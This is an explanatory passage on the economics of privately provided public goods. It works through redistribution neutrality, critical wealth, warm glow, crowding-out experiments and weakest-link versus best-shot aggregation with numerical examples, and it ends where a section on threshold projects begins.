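Redistribution between A and B is neutral only while each has at least 40 of the 120. Below 40, the poorer one gives nothing and so cannot offset further losses by giving less. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian concluded in *On the private provision of public goods* that larger redistributions change who contributes, and therefore change provision.

Suppose A has 90 and B has 30. If both gave, provision would still be 40 and each would keep 40, but B has only 30, so he gives nothing. A splits her 90 equally between herself and the public good, and *G* rises to 45. If A owns all 120, she gives 60, which is the efficient amount, but B has no private consumption.

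### The critical wealth

When everyone has the same tastes, a single level of wealth separates the people who give from those who don't. The condition in Warr's proof implies that people who face the same *G* all stop giving at the same level of private consumption, *w*<sup>∗</sup>.

Someone who owns more than *w*<sup>∗</sup> keeps *w*<sup>∗</sup> and gives the rest, *w<sub>i</sub>* − *w*<sup>∗</sup>. Someone who owns less gives nothing, a corner solution, because even if she keeps everything, private consumption is still worth more to her than another unit of the public good. Faias and colleagues therefore define *w*<sup>∗</sup> as the minimum income at which a person chooses to contribute.

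The rule can hold even when people are altruistic. In *Contribution to a public good with altruistic preferences*, Banerjee (2025) studies a group whose members also care about each other's well-being but can't give each other money. There is still a critical income, and each contributor gives whatever she has above it.

The critical wealth isn't a fixed poverty line, because it depends on *G*, which depends on everybody's wealth. In equilibrium, the gifts of everyone above *w*<sup>∗</sup> must add up to *G*:

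*G* = the sum of (*w<sub>i</sub>* − *w*<sup>∗</sup>) over everyone with *w<sub>i</sub>* > *w*<sup>∗</sup>

With the tastes of A and B, a contributor keeps an amount equal to *G*, so *w*<sup>∗</sup> = *G*. If *k* people give and own *W* between them, they keep *kG* and the remainder is the public good. Then *W* − *kG* = *G*, which gives

*G* = *W*/(*k* + 1)

We can find *k* by starting with the richest person and adding people in order of wealth until the next one would not want to give. Suppose five people have wealth of 100, 80, 50, 40 and 30. If only the richest gave, *G* would be 50, and the person with 80 would also want to give. With two givers, *G* is 180/3 = 60. The other three each have less than 60, so they give nothing and *k* is 2.

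| Wealth | Gift | Keeps | Private consumption × provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 2,400 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 1,800 |

If the five shared the same total equally, each would have 60 and give 10. Provision would be 50, and the product would be 2,500 for everyone. The unequal group provides more, and even its third-richest member is better off than under equality, although she owns 10 less.

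As in Olson's model, the people at the top pay for the public good and everyone else free rides. But in this model everyone has the same stake in the good, and the richest contribute only because they have more to spare. The free riders are still the worst off, even after the richest person has given away 40% of her wealth.

### Which transfers raise provision?

Suppose the person with 30 hands 10 to the person with 100. Provision *G* can't stay at 60, because *w*<sup>∗</sup> would then stay at 60 too, and the richest person would give all of the extra 10, raising provision to 70. As *G* rises, *w*<sup>∗</sup> rises with it, so both givers keep more for themselves. The two givers now own 190, so *G* is 190/3, or about 63.3. The richest person gives 46.7 instead of 40, while the person with 80 cuts her gift from 20 to 16.7.

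In a group of any size, provision rises whenever the contributors' total wealth rises, so a transfer from a non-contributor to a contributor always increases it. A transfer between two non-contributors doesn't change provision, as long as neither ends up above *w*<sup>∗</sup>.

It follows that with identical tastes, a mean-preserving spread of wealth cannot reduce provision. A transfer from a poorer person to a richer one leaves provision unchanged if it is between two contributors or two non-contributors. Otherwise, it adds more to the richer person's gift than it takes from the poorer one's. Olson's claim therefore holds here in a form that his own linear model also supports, namely that more inequality either raises provision or leaves it unchanged.

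This pattern can fail when tastes differ, because a rich person may not be a contributor. Suppose A is as before but B cares three times as much about private consumption, so that he gives only if he owns more than 3*G*. If A owns 50 and B owns 70, A gives 25 and B gives nothing, because he would need to own more than 75. If 2 more units go from A to B, A gives 24 and B still gives nothing, so wealth is more unequal and provision is lower. The effect on provision depends on whether wealth moves towards contributors, and only identical tastes guarantee that the contributors are the rich.

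The rule also depends on fixed prices. When people buy several private goods, a transfer from non-contributors to contributors changes total demand for these goods, which changes prices and everyone's real income. Faias and colleagues report a result by Villanacci and Zenginobuz that such a transfer can then raise or lower provision of the public good.

### Giving in a large population

If the five-person economy is made five times larger, so that five people have 100, five have 80, and so on, the distribution of wealth stays the same. But the five richest people alone would provide 500/6, or about 83. That is more than the next group's 80, so nobody else gives. Each of the richest gives about 17 instead of 40, and the share of people who give falls from two fifths to one fifth.

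More copies can't reduce the share below one fifth, because everyone in the top group has exactly the same wealth. Without such ties, the share keeps falling. Suppose wealth is evenly spaced up to a maximum of 100:

| People | Number who give | Share who give | Provision | Average gift among givers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% | 87 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% | 98.6 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,400 | 0.14% | 99.9 | 0.07 |

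Provision can't exceed 100 in this example, because at that point even the richest person would stop giving. If a fixed share of a growing population each gave at least some fixed amount, total gifts would eventually pass 100. So as the population grows, *w*<sup>∗</sup> must rise towards the wealth of the richest person, and only people almost that wealthy remain above it.

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, proved in general that the share of people who contribute falls towards zero as the economy grows. Economists had often used this model to describe charity, but he concluded that it failed to match "even the broadest empirical observations" about giving. His encyclopedia article *Philanthropy, Economics of* reports that in the last decades of the twentieth century over two thirds of Americans gave to charity in any given year, and that households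 gave more than 2% of their income on average. By contrast, the million people in the table together own about 50 million and give only about 100 in total.

He took this as a reason to add other motives to the model, such as enjoyment of giving. Another response is to drop the assumption that everyone wants the same public good. Chung's *Differentiated Public Goods* (2024) gives citizens different preferences over different public goods, and can then explain why many people contribute and contribute a lot.

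Andreoni's evidence is about large populations. It shows that the model leaves out something important about why ordinary people give to charity, but it doesn't test the model's prediction that a substantial share of a small group, such as five neighbours or ten states, will give. The missing motives could also matter in small groups, but they would be harder to detect there because the model already predicts a good deal of giving.

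### Who gains from the higher provision?

When A has 90 and B has 30, private consumption times public good provision is 45 × 45 = 2,025 for A, up from 1,600 under equality. For B it is 30 × 45 = 1,350, so he is worse off than under equality. Each further unit transferred from B to A makes B even worse off, because he loses one unit of private consumption and gains only half a unit of public good.

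Yet the sum of their utilities rises at first. At 80 and 40, both people keep 40 and provision is 40, so a unit of either good is worth the same to both of them. If B hands A one unit, A keeps half and gives half, and gains a full unit's worth because she enjoys both halves. B loses one unit but gets half of it back through the public good, so A's gain is twice B's loss. With this example's logarithmic utility, the sum peaks at 90 and 30. If utility were instead the product of private consumption and the public good, the sum would keep rising until A owned all 120.

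This is a case of a more general result. De Meza, Itaya and Myles (1997) proved in *In praise of inequality* that society can raise total welfare by making incomes unequal enough that only the rich provide the public good. The gain begins when the poorer person stops contributing.

The argument supports inequality less than the title suggests. Taxing two people with equal wealth 30 each for the public good gives both a product of 1,800. The sum of utilities is then higher than when wealth is divided 90 and 30, and B is better off than under any division that favours A. Inequality helps in this example because nothing else makes people pay for the public good. In *Income Distribution, Taxation, and the Private Provision of Public Goods* (2002), Itaya, de Meza and Myles find that a government restricted to income taxation should create enough inequality that some people do not contribute.

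The conclusion also depends on the public goods involved. Dasgupta (2009), in *Why Praise Inequality?*, shows that it fails for some preferences when the public good is impure, meaning that a contribution also benefits the giver in a way that others don't share. Itaya, Mizushima and Myles (2025), in *Does Equal Income Maximize Social Welfare When Multiple Pure Public Goods Are Privately Provided?*, found that with several public goods, ranges of inequality in which redistribution is neutral alternate with ranges in which it isn't.

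### When everyone gains

B loses because he alone pays for the increase in A's contribution. In a larger group, each poor person pays for a small part of the increase but benefits from all of it. Suppose one person has 80 and nine others have 38 each. Only the richest person contributes, and she gives 40. If each of the other nine transfers 2 to her, she has 98 and contributes 49.

| | Provision | Rich person's product | Each poor person's product |
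|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 40 | 40 × 40 = 1,600 | 38 × 40 = 1,520 |
| After the transfer | 49 | 49 × 49 = 2,401 | 36 × 49 = 1,764 |

This transfer from poor to rich makes everyone better off, so it is a Pareto improvement. The poor are also better off than they would be under perfect equality. If all ten had 42.2, provision would be about 38.4 and each person's product would be about 1,472.

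To see when this works, suppose *m* non-contributors each hand over one unit. Let *a* be the part of each extra unit of the contributors' wealth that ends up in the public good, and let *v* be the most that a particular non-contributor would pay for one more unit of it. Provision rises by *a* × *m*, so that person gains from a small transfer if

*a* × *m* × *v* > 1

With the tastes in the example, *a* is 1/(*k* + 1) when there are *k* contributors, and *v* is the person's own wealth divided by *G*. For each of the nine, the left-hand side is ½ × 9 × 0.95, or about 4.3, so the first unit they pay brings them more than four times what it costs.

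A non-contributor's *v* can't be above 1, or she would already be giving, so she can gain from a transfer only if *a* × *m* is more than 1. Between A and B it is only ½, which is why B always loses. In the five-person economy, with three non-contributors and two givers, it is exactly 1, so all three non-contributors would lose. The 25-person economy has the same distribution of wealth and differs only in the number of people, but it has twenty non-contributors and five givers, so *a* × *m* is 20/6. Even people with only 30, whose *v* is 0.36, gain slightly from a small transfer there.

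In *Pareto-Improving Redistribution and Pure Public Goods*, Cornes and Sandler (2000) showed that everyone can gain in this way. They say the crucial factors include a large number of non-contributors and a high marginal valuation of the public good among them. Faias and colleagues point out that Andreoni's result makes such cases more likely, because almost everyone in a large economy is a non-contributor.

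High valuation is the harder condition to meet when some people are very poor. If one of the ten people in the example had only 5, her *v* would be 0.125 and the left-hand side about 0.56, so she would lose from an equal payment. The gains can also be very uneven. The nine poor people would do best by paying the rich person about 14.6 each, which would raise each poor person's product from 1,520 to about 2,470, while the rich person's product would rise from 1,600 to about 11,100.

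The poor also have to act together. If only one of the nine hands over 2, provision rises to 41 and his product falls from 1,520 to 1,476. If the other eight pay and he doesn't, his product is 38 × 48 = 1,824, compared with 1,764 if he joins them. He does better by not paying in either case, so a transfer that would benefit all ten won't happen voluntarily.

A government could instead collect a tax of 2 from each of the nine and spend the 18 on the public good. The rich person would cut her gift from 40 to 31, total provision would be 49, and everyone would end up exactly as they do when the 18 goes to her.

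## When does the neutrality result fail?

In the cases so far, a transfer changed provision only if it made someone stop giving or involved someone who wasn't already giving. Small transfers between contributors can also change provision. The neutrality proof relies on different people's gifts being perfect substitutes, and they may not be, for several ordinary reasons, even when provision is the sum of the gifts.

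### When one person's money buys more

Suppose A pays 1 for a unit of the public good, as before, but B pays 2. A still keeps an amount equal to *G*. B stops giving sooner, because each unit costs him twice as much private consumption, and he keeps 2*G*. A therefore provides *w<sub>A</sub>* − *G* units and B provides (*w<sub>B</sub>* − 2*G*)/2. Adding these up and solving for *G* gives

*G* = (*w<sub>A</sub>* + *w<sub>B</sub>*/2)/3

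as long as both contribute. B's wealth counts for half as much as A's because it buys half as much.

| Wealth of A and B | Units from A | Units from B | Provision | A's product | B's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 70 | 21.7 | 6.7 | 28.3 | 803 | 1,606 |
| 60 and 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 900 | 1,800 |

If B spent 10 less on the public good and A spent 10 more, provision would rise by 5 units, so the old outcome is no longer an equilibrium. Both respond by giving a little less, and provision ends up 1.7 units higher than it started.

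B is better off after giving A 10. He had been spending 13.3 on 6.7 units of the public good. Now he spends nothing more on it, so he keeps 60 instead of 56.7 and also enjoys higher provision. He gains because A can supply the good more cheaply than he can. He doesn't need a contract, since A spends much of the money on the public good for her own sake. Unlike the poor contributors who gave to a rich neighbour in the last section, he gains even though he acts alone. The economists Buchholz and Konrad, and later Ihori, analysed payments of this kind. In this example, 10 is also the most B would want to pay, because beyond that point he has no spending of his own on the public good left to cut, and each further unit costs him more than it brings.

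The transfer makes wealth more equal, which could never raise provision when tastes and costs were identical. B contributes in this example only if he is richer than A, so any transfer from him to her while both are giving narrows the gap. Provision rises because the money moves to the person who uses it better. If A were already richer, a transfer to her would raise both provision and inequality.

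Differences in productivity can also discourage a contributor from lowering his own cost. Suppose A has wealth of 50, B has 70, and B halves his cost to 1. Provision rises to 40 and A's product doubles to 1,600. But B's product falls slightly, from 1,606 to 1,600, because A cuts her gift from 21.7 to 10 and leaves him to pay for most of the public good.

### When people enjoy giving

Now let both pay 1 per unit again, but suppose B gets some satisfaction from giving, which economists call a *warm glow*. His utility is

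*U* = ln(*x*) + ln(*G* + *g<sub>B</sub>*)

so a unit he gives himself counts twice for him, once for what it does and once because it came from him. A cares only about *G*, as before. B now keeps (*G* + *g<sub>B</sub>*)/2, and provision when both contribute is

*G* = (3*w<sub>A</sub>* + 2*w<sub>B</sub>*)/7

With 60 each, provision is 42.9. If 10 moves from B to A, it rises to 44.3.

B enjoys giving, so he cuts his gift by only 7.1 and reduces his private consumption by the rest of the loss.

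Andreoni (1990) showed that provision rises when money moves from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones. Altruism here means caring about the total provided, not about one's own contribution, so A is more altruistic than B, who enjoys giving, even though B gives more when they are equally rich. At a given level of provision, A would put all of an extra unit of wealth into the public good, whereas B would put in two thirds and keep a third.

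The same difference makes crowding out incomplete. If the government takes 10 from B and spends it on the public good, provision also rises by 1.4, because private gifts fall by about 8.6, or 86% of the tax. If the government taxed only A, private gifts would fall by the full amount of the tax.

The giver's extra benefit can be practical as well as emotional. Portugal's army, for example, contributed to NATO's defence but also fought for Portugal in Angola. Cornes and Sandler studied such goods, called impure public goods because they also benefit the giver privately. The algebra is the same whether the private benefit is practical or emotional.

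Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, proved that even with warm glow, crowding out tends either to zero or to one-for-one as the number of donors grows. It tends to a value in between only by coincidence.

If *n* people have B's tastes and 60 each, provision is 120*n*/(*n* + 3). This never reaches 120, so individual gifts shrink towards zero as *n* grows. An outside grant to the public good reduces private gifts by 40% of its value when there are two donors and by 97% when there are 100. Each donor offsets part of the increase left by the others, so little of it remains when there are many donors.

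If the pleasure instead depends only on the size of one's own gift, utility is ln(*x*) + ln(*G*) + ln(*g*). In a large group, another unit of *G* hardly matters to anyone, so each person divides 60 between private consumption and the pleasure of giving, and gives about 30 whatever the others or the government do. Ribar and Wilhelm show that, under fairly weak assumptions, this happens whenever the pleasure of giving the first dollar doesn't fade as the total grows. This form of warm glow also avoids the prediction that almost nobody in a large population gives.

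### When nobody knows what the others can afford

In the proof, A knows exactly how much B's gift will change. Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, drop this assumption from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model. Each player knows her own income but only the probabilities of everyone else's. This usually makes the problem very hard to solve, because she has to consider every gift the others might make. But for certain utility functions, including private consumption multiplied by the amount of the public good, she only needs to consider the average of what the others might give.

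Let A and B maximise the expected value of that product. A has 60, and B has either 10 or 110 with equal probability, for an average of 60. In equilibrium A gives 18.6, while B gives 45.7 if he is rich and nothing if he is poor, so expected provision is 41.4. If B had 60 for certain, provision would be 40. Uncertainty raises expected provision because B gives more when he is rich but can't give less than zero when he is poor.

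Now suppose the government taxes all income at 10% and pays each person back 6, the average amount it collects from each. A still has 60, and B has either 15 or 105. The tax moves no money between them on average, and B still gives only when he is rich. Yet expected provision falls to 40.7, because the tax has narrowed the range of B's possible incomes.

With other tastes, provision can rise instead. Barbieri and Malueg show that the direction depends on whether a player's gift rises more and more steeply with income or levels off. They also give an example in which a government spends the revenue from a proportional income tax on the public good, and total provision falls. A proportional tax reduces uncertainty about incomes as well as replacing gifts, so gifts can fall by more than the tax raises. But if the tax is a fixed amount and falls on people who would contribute at any income they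 might have, provision doesn't change, as the neutrality result predicts.

### Several public goods and changing prices

Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, work through a case with two people, A and B, and two public goods, which we can call a canal and a school. Total wealth is again 120. A puts twice as much weight on the canal as on the school, and B does the reverse.

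| Wealth of A and B | Canal | School | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 70 and 50 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 80 |
| 80 and 40 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 80 |
| 90 and 30 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 80 |

In the first three rows, A pays only for the canal and B only for the school. When money moves to A, nobody can offset the change, because neither gives anything to the other's favourite. The total stays the same, but the mix shifts towards the canal. When A has 80 and B has 40, the mix is also inefficient, because both could gain if some of the canal money went to the school and B compensated A. Once A has more than 80, she starts giving to the school too. Transfers are then neutral again until her wealth reaches about 107, because each can replace the other's gifts to the school.

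Cornes and Itaya find that a transfer between two people who give to different public goods can still be neutral if a chain of other contributors links them. Suppose A gives only to the canal, C gives only to the school, and B gives to both. If 5 is transferred from A to C, A can give 5 less to the canal, B can move 5 from the school to the canal, and C can give 5 more to the school. Both public goods and everyone's private consumption are then unchanged. Neutrality fails if the transfer is larger than A's gift to the canal or B's gift to the school.

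The standard proof also assumes that contributors ignore any effect they have on prices. That is reasonable for a farmer, but a large country that spends more on defence may change the prices at which it trades other goods. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality fails when countries take this effect into account, even if they are identical in technology, tastes and endowments. There is no simple rule for whether provision then rises or falls.

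### Crowding out in the laboratory

Charity data can't easily show which assumption has failed, so Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, designed a game in which neutrality should hold. In it, 108 economics students played in groups of three. Each player could contribute up to seven tokens, and the cash payoffs made three the equilibrium contribution, although the group would do best if everyone gave six. Andreoni imposed a "tax" on some groups by making the first two tokens compulsory. The equilibrium was then for each player to give one more voluntarily, for the same total of three.

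Students without the tax gave 2.78 tokens on average, and those with it gave 3.35, including the two-token tax. The tax therefore raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens, so crowding out was 71.5%. Students stayed in the same group for four rounds at a time. In the last of the four, when cooperation could no longer influence a partner's later choices, crowding out was 84%.

Some of the difference arises because the taxed students couldn't choose zero or one token. Without the tax, about 16% of choices were that low, and raising them all to two would add about 0.25 to the untaxed average, or almost half the gap. But this can't explain why the taxed students chose four or more tokens 39% of the time, compared with 26% for the others. Andreoni also checked whether students were just choosing numbers near the middle of the table. When he showed them the original table with a minimum of two tokens,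 they again gave an average of 3.35.

He thought the results were broadly consistent with warm glow, but acknowledged that they were not direct evidence about motives. A tax also guarantees that the other two players will each give at least two tokens, so people who want to cooperate but hate being exploited may feel safer giving more.

Later experiments found less departure from the theory. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* describes a version of the experiment with two tax levels and new groups in every round. Crowding out was complete in two of the three comparisons and incomplete only in the one most like Andreoni's. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann repeated his conditions in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* and found almost complete crowding out. The laboratory evidence therefore suggests that neutrality is a fairly good approximation in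 small groups playing for money, and leaves some doubt about how much warm glow there is to explain.

### Redistribution in the laboratory

A tax experiment tests redistribution only indirectly. *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions* (Chan, Mestelman and colleagues, 1996) varied the players' incomes instead. Over 15 rounds, it compared groups of three players with equal incomes to groups of one rich and two poorer players. The players have the same best response as A and B in the original example.

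Group totals followed the model, with more of the public good where incomes were more unequal, but the poor gave more than predicted and the rich gave less. Chan, Godby and colleagues suggest in *Equity theory and the voluntary provision of public goods* that people dislike giving a larger or smaller share of their income than others do. This dislike would push behaviour in the observed direction, since in the standard model the rich give a much larger share than the poor.

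Each of the 1996 groups kept the same distribution throughout, so nobody experienced a redistribution. Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger (2009), in *Income redistribution and public good provision*, also point out that several combinations of individual gifts could be an equilibrium in that game, which may have confused the players. They designed a new game for 128 students in groups of four, with 80 tokens per group. In some groups, everyone had 20 tokens for ten rounds, and then two members had 15 and two had 25 for another ten. Other groups had the reverse order. The rest kept one distribution throughout, to show how much contributions change just because a game restarts.

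In equilibrium, each player keeps 13 tokens regardless of income. Players with equal incomes should therefore give 7 each, while players with unequal incomes should give 2 or 12, and the predicted group total is 28 in both cases. In the experiment, redistribution had no detectable effect on the total. But players changed their contributions by less than the model predicts, and the poor overcontributed more than the rich. Players who became poorer adjusted more than those who became richer, although Maurice and colleagues report in the 2013 version that this difference was not statistically significant.

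This is good evidence that neutrality holds for total contributions, but the test covers an easier case than the theorem does. Keeping 13 is best whatever the others do, so players never had to work out how their partners would respond. That is the hard part of the argument when A and B adjust to each other. The result may also depend on the group's make-up, since with equal numbers of rich and poor, one side's mistakes can cancel the other's.

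Rouaix, Figuières and Willinger (2012) tested larger differences in income in *The trade-off between welfare and equality in a public good experiment*. They found that making incomes unequal raised welfare because the rich increased their contributions by more than the poor reduced theirs, as De Meza, Itaya and Myles had predicted.

### Government grants to charities

Outside the laboratory, early estimates of crowding out were much lower. Andreoni cites three sets of studies of American giving that put it at about 5%, 13% and 28%. Ribar and Wilhelm followed 125 American international relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992 and found little crowding out. They chose these charities because American donors were unlikely to benefit from them personally. They also controlled for lasting differences between organisations, changes of chief executive and yearly changes in need. A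 famine, for example, could raise both grants and donations and so hide any crowding out.

They argue that the laboratory and field results are both correct because the groups differ in size. In a group of three students, each still has a reason to care about the total, while a relief charity has so many donors that only the pleasure of giving still affects how much each one gives. On this account, redistribution among the donors of a big charity would not be neutral either.

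But a grant affects the charity as well as its donors. Andreoni and Payne, in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, studied more than 8,000 charities and estimated crowding out at about 72%, almost exactly the figure from the 1993 experiment. However, most of the fall in donations came from charities doing less fundraising after they received a grant, not from donors who felt they had already given through their taxes. The neutrality model doesn't include fundraising, so even a high rate of crowding out in charity data isn't necessarily evidence that donors behave as the model predicts.

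## Does it matter how contributions combine?

In all the models so far, the public good is the sum of the gifts, so 20 from A and 20 from B make 40. Economists call the rule by which contributions combine an *aggregation technology*, and a sum is one of several. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates three with the defence of a city. If the city's safety depends on the strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers will climb over the lowest point of the wall, only the smallest contribution matters, and the rule is called *weakest link*. If the city has several walls and only the highest one counts, the rule is called *best shot*.

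The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared these rules in 1983. He imagined a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea floods everyone once it gets over the lowest dyke. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* lists other examples, such as a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship and an orchestra that one bad player can spoil.

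### The same 120 under three rules

Suppose A and B live on the island, have 60 each, and pay one unit for each unit of height on their own coast. A gains nothing by building higher than B, so her best response is to match him, up to the height she would choose if he always matched her. That height is 30, which costs half her wealth and maximizes the product of what she has left, 60 − *g*, and the height, *g*. The same is true of B, so each will match the other up to 30.

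Any equal pair of gifts from 0 to 30 is a Nash equilibrium. If both players give 10, an eleventh unit from A is wasted, and if she gives only 9, the island's protection falls to 9. Varian treats the highest equilibrium as the likely outcome because both players prefer it to the others. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his original paper, also puts the equilibrium there. The figures below use this equilibrium, but the players reach it only if each expects the other to give 30.

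With 90 and 30, A would match B up to 45, but B stops at 15, so provision is 15.

Under best shot, a second gift adds nothing to provision. When each player has 60, there are two equilibria, in each of which one player gives 30 and the other gives nothing. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives, because the product of private consumption and provision is 1,800 for the free rider and 900 for the giver. When A has 90 and B has 30, only A gives, and she gives 45. Her product is then 2,025, compared with 1,350 if she gave nothing and B gave 15.

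| Rule | Provision at 60 and 60 | Provision at 90 and 30 | Efficient provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| Weakest link | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Best shot | 30 | 45 | 60 |

The efficient level of provision is lower under weakest link because both people have to build every unit of height. Two people with equal wealth reach that level without outside help. Neither can free ride, because building less would reduce the height they benefit from themselves.

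Inequality therefore lowers provision under weakest link but can raise it under best shot. Under weakest link, provision is half the poorer person's wealth, so even a small transfer from B to A reduces it. Under best shot, provision rises with A's wealth if she is the one who gives. But when A has 70 and B has 50, there is also an equilibrium in which B gives 25 and A gives nothing, which makes provision lower than under equality. This equilibrium disappears once A owns more than twice as much as B.

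Inequality's effect reverses just as sharply in larger groups. The five people with 100, 80, 50, 40 and 30 provided 60 when gifts were added, compared with 50 under equality. With a weakest link they provide 15, compared with 30. Adding people with different means or costs lowers provision further in the weakest-link case, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who can contribute very little.

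Unequal stakes have a similar effect. The largest stake determines provision in Olson's linear model, but the smallest does in a weakest-link model. If each member of the ten-person village had to maintain one section of a dyke, ten equals would still provide 1, but the estate owner and nine cottagers would provide only 0.31, instead of the 25 they provide in Olson's model. If one person owned all the land, provision would be zero, because the other nine would have no reason to maintain their sections.

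Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot, and their laboratory experiments strongly confirmed this. But their players moved one after another, so the second could see what the first had given. This makes the highest weakest-link equilibrium much easier to reach than when players have to guess what others will give.

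*All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which players didn't know how much they had to contribute to reach a threshold. This uncertainty made groups less likely to reach the threshold under weakest link, where others can't make up for one low contribution, but it didn't affect contributions when they were added together. Non-binding pledges made groups more likely to succeed, particularly under weakest link.

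### Paying for the weakest link

When A has 90 and B has 30, A keeps 75 and the public good is only 15. Multiplying what each keeps by the public good gives 1,125 for A and 225 for B. If A gives B 10, he has 40 and contributes 20. She matches his contribution and keeps 60, so her product rises to 1,200 and his to 400. Both gain, even though A gave the money unconditionally.

She gains because B spends half of anything he receives on his dyke. One more unit of height costs her 3, since she has to give B 2 and spend 1 on her own coast. At first another unit is worth 75/15 = 5 to her, which is more than it costs. After she has transferred 10, it is worth 60/20 = 3, and she stops. She wouldn't share the wealth equally, because that would reduce her product to 900, although it would raise provision to the efficient 30.

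A could also build part of B's dyke herself. If she added 10 units to it, B would reduce his own work from 15 to 10, and both would end up exactly as they do with the cash. Making B more productive can also help. In *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, Barbieri and Malueg (2019) find that when players don't know one another's costs, a reduction in just one player's likely costs benefits everyone. But when contributions are summed, a more productive player can end up worse off, as B did when he halved his cost.

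In a larger group, helping the poorest member is itself a public good. Among the five people above, the richest would give 10 to the poorest, bringing provision to 20. The person with 80 would have paid up to 6.7 if nobody else had, but now she benefits for free. The richest person stops at 10 because the two poorest then have 40 each, and raising provision further would mean helping both. Another unit of provision would cost her 5 and is worth only 3.5 to her.

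Brooks objects that A might not need B at all. Suppose the island is square and each of them owns half. A can extend her dyke along the border between the two properties and keep out the water that comes over B's side. She then has to build the length of three sides of the square instead of two, so each unit of height costs her 1.5 times as much.

With 90, A would build a complete ring 30 units high and keep 45. Her product would be 1,350, more than the 1,200 she gets by helping B. B would build to 15 and have a product of 225, the same as without A's help. So the argument for helping the weakest link works only if separate protection is impossible or expensive. Brooks also points out that separate protection wastes effort, since the inner wall would be unnecessary if the two could agree on a common height.

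### Contributions that partly replace each other

Most joint work falls between a sum, where only the total contribution matters, and a weakest link, where only the smallest contribution matters. A farmer who clears weeds from her own field helps the whole valley, but the weeds will come back if her neighbours do nothing. She can make up for some of their neglect by working more, but not all of it.

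Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose a group wants to produce a given result as cheaply as possible, and one member's work becomes 1% more expensive relative to another's. The elasticity is the percentage by which the group would change the ratio of the two members' contributions. It is zero for a weakest link, where the group needs equal amounts from everyone whatever they cost, and infinite for a sum, where the group would switch entirely to the cheaper member.

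An elasticity of 1 is easy to solve for A and B. Let provision be

*G* = 2√(*g<sub>A</sub>* × *g<sub>B</sub>*)

Each person's best choice is then to give a third of their wealth, whatever the other gives. If they have 60 each, they both give 20 and provision is 40, the same as the sum of their gifts. When one has 90 and the other 30, they give 30 and 10, and provision is only 34.6. In 1993, the economist Richard Cornes gave several similar examples, in which greater equality raises provision because contributions are partly complementary.

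Ray, Baland and Dagnelie (2007), in *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects*, looked for the point at which inequality begins to help. In their model, members differ in their stakes, not their wealth, and the yardstick is joint surplus. With an elasticity of *e*, the group's benefit is

*B* = (*g*<sub>1</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + … + *g<sub>n</sub>*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>α/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/*e*

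and α is a number between 0 and 1 that builds in diminishing returns. Economists call this a constant-elasticity function. Each member chooses a gift to maximise their own share of *B* minus the gift.

Ray and colleagues proved that if the elasticity is 2 or lower, equal stakes maximize joint surplus, and any transfer that narrows the gap between two stakes raises it. For any elasticity above 2, some unequal division does better than equality at some group sizes.

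The case where *e* is 2 and α is ½ shows where the threshold comes from. Multiplying the benefit by 20, to match the earlier example of Olson's model, gives

*B* = 20(√*g*<sub>1</sub> + … + √*g<sub>n</sub>*)

A member with stake *s* then gives 100*s*², which adds 200*s* to the group's benefit. Since the stakes add up to one, the total benefit is 200 however they are divided. The total cost is 100 times the sum of the squared stakes, so it is lowest when the stakes are equal. When they are unequal, a member with a large stake provides a lot of benefit that the others could have provided between them at a lower total cost.

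In general, a member's equilibrium gift is proportional to *s<sup>e</sup>*. At an elasticity of 2, twice the stake means four times the gift, and at an elasticity of 3 it means eight times. Above 2, concentrating the stakes therefore raises the total benefit, sometimes by more than it raises the cost. The joint surplus for a group of ten, with the same α and the same factor of 20, is:

| Elasticity | Ten equal stakes | Two members with half each | One owner |
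|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 150 | 100 |
| 3 | 60 | 106 | 100 |
| 4 | 41 | 94 | 100 |
| Infinite (sum) | 19 | 75 | 100 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, because a lower elasticity also makes each additional contributor more valuable. The last row is Olson's case, in which a single owner does best. At an elasticity of 3, two equal owners do better than one or ten.

In Ray and colleagues' simulations with an elasticity above 2, the best division was often equal stakes for a few members and nothing for the rest, and sometimes unequal stakes for just two. A single owner did best only when the elasticity was at least about 3, and for some values of α at least 4.5. They concluded that fairly little complementarity is enough to favour equality over complete concentration. If each additional unit of a person's work is more burdensome than the last, equality remains best at elasticities somewhat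 above 2.

Whether real projects fall below the threshold is an empirical question. Ray and colleagues cite studies of irrigation in which larger landowners did more maintenance where land was more unequal, but the canals were in worse condition overall. We would expect this pattern if small farmers' work is hard to replace, but it doesn't measure the elasticity.

### Projects that need a minimum amount

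Some public goods, such as a drain for a field, are useless until they are finished. Baland and Platteau describe a model by Gaspart and colleagues (1998) in which a project produces its full benefit if contributions reach a fixed cost, and nothing if they fall short.

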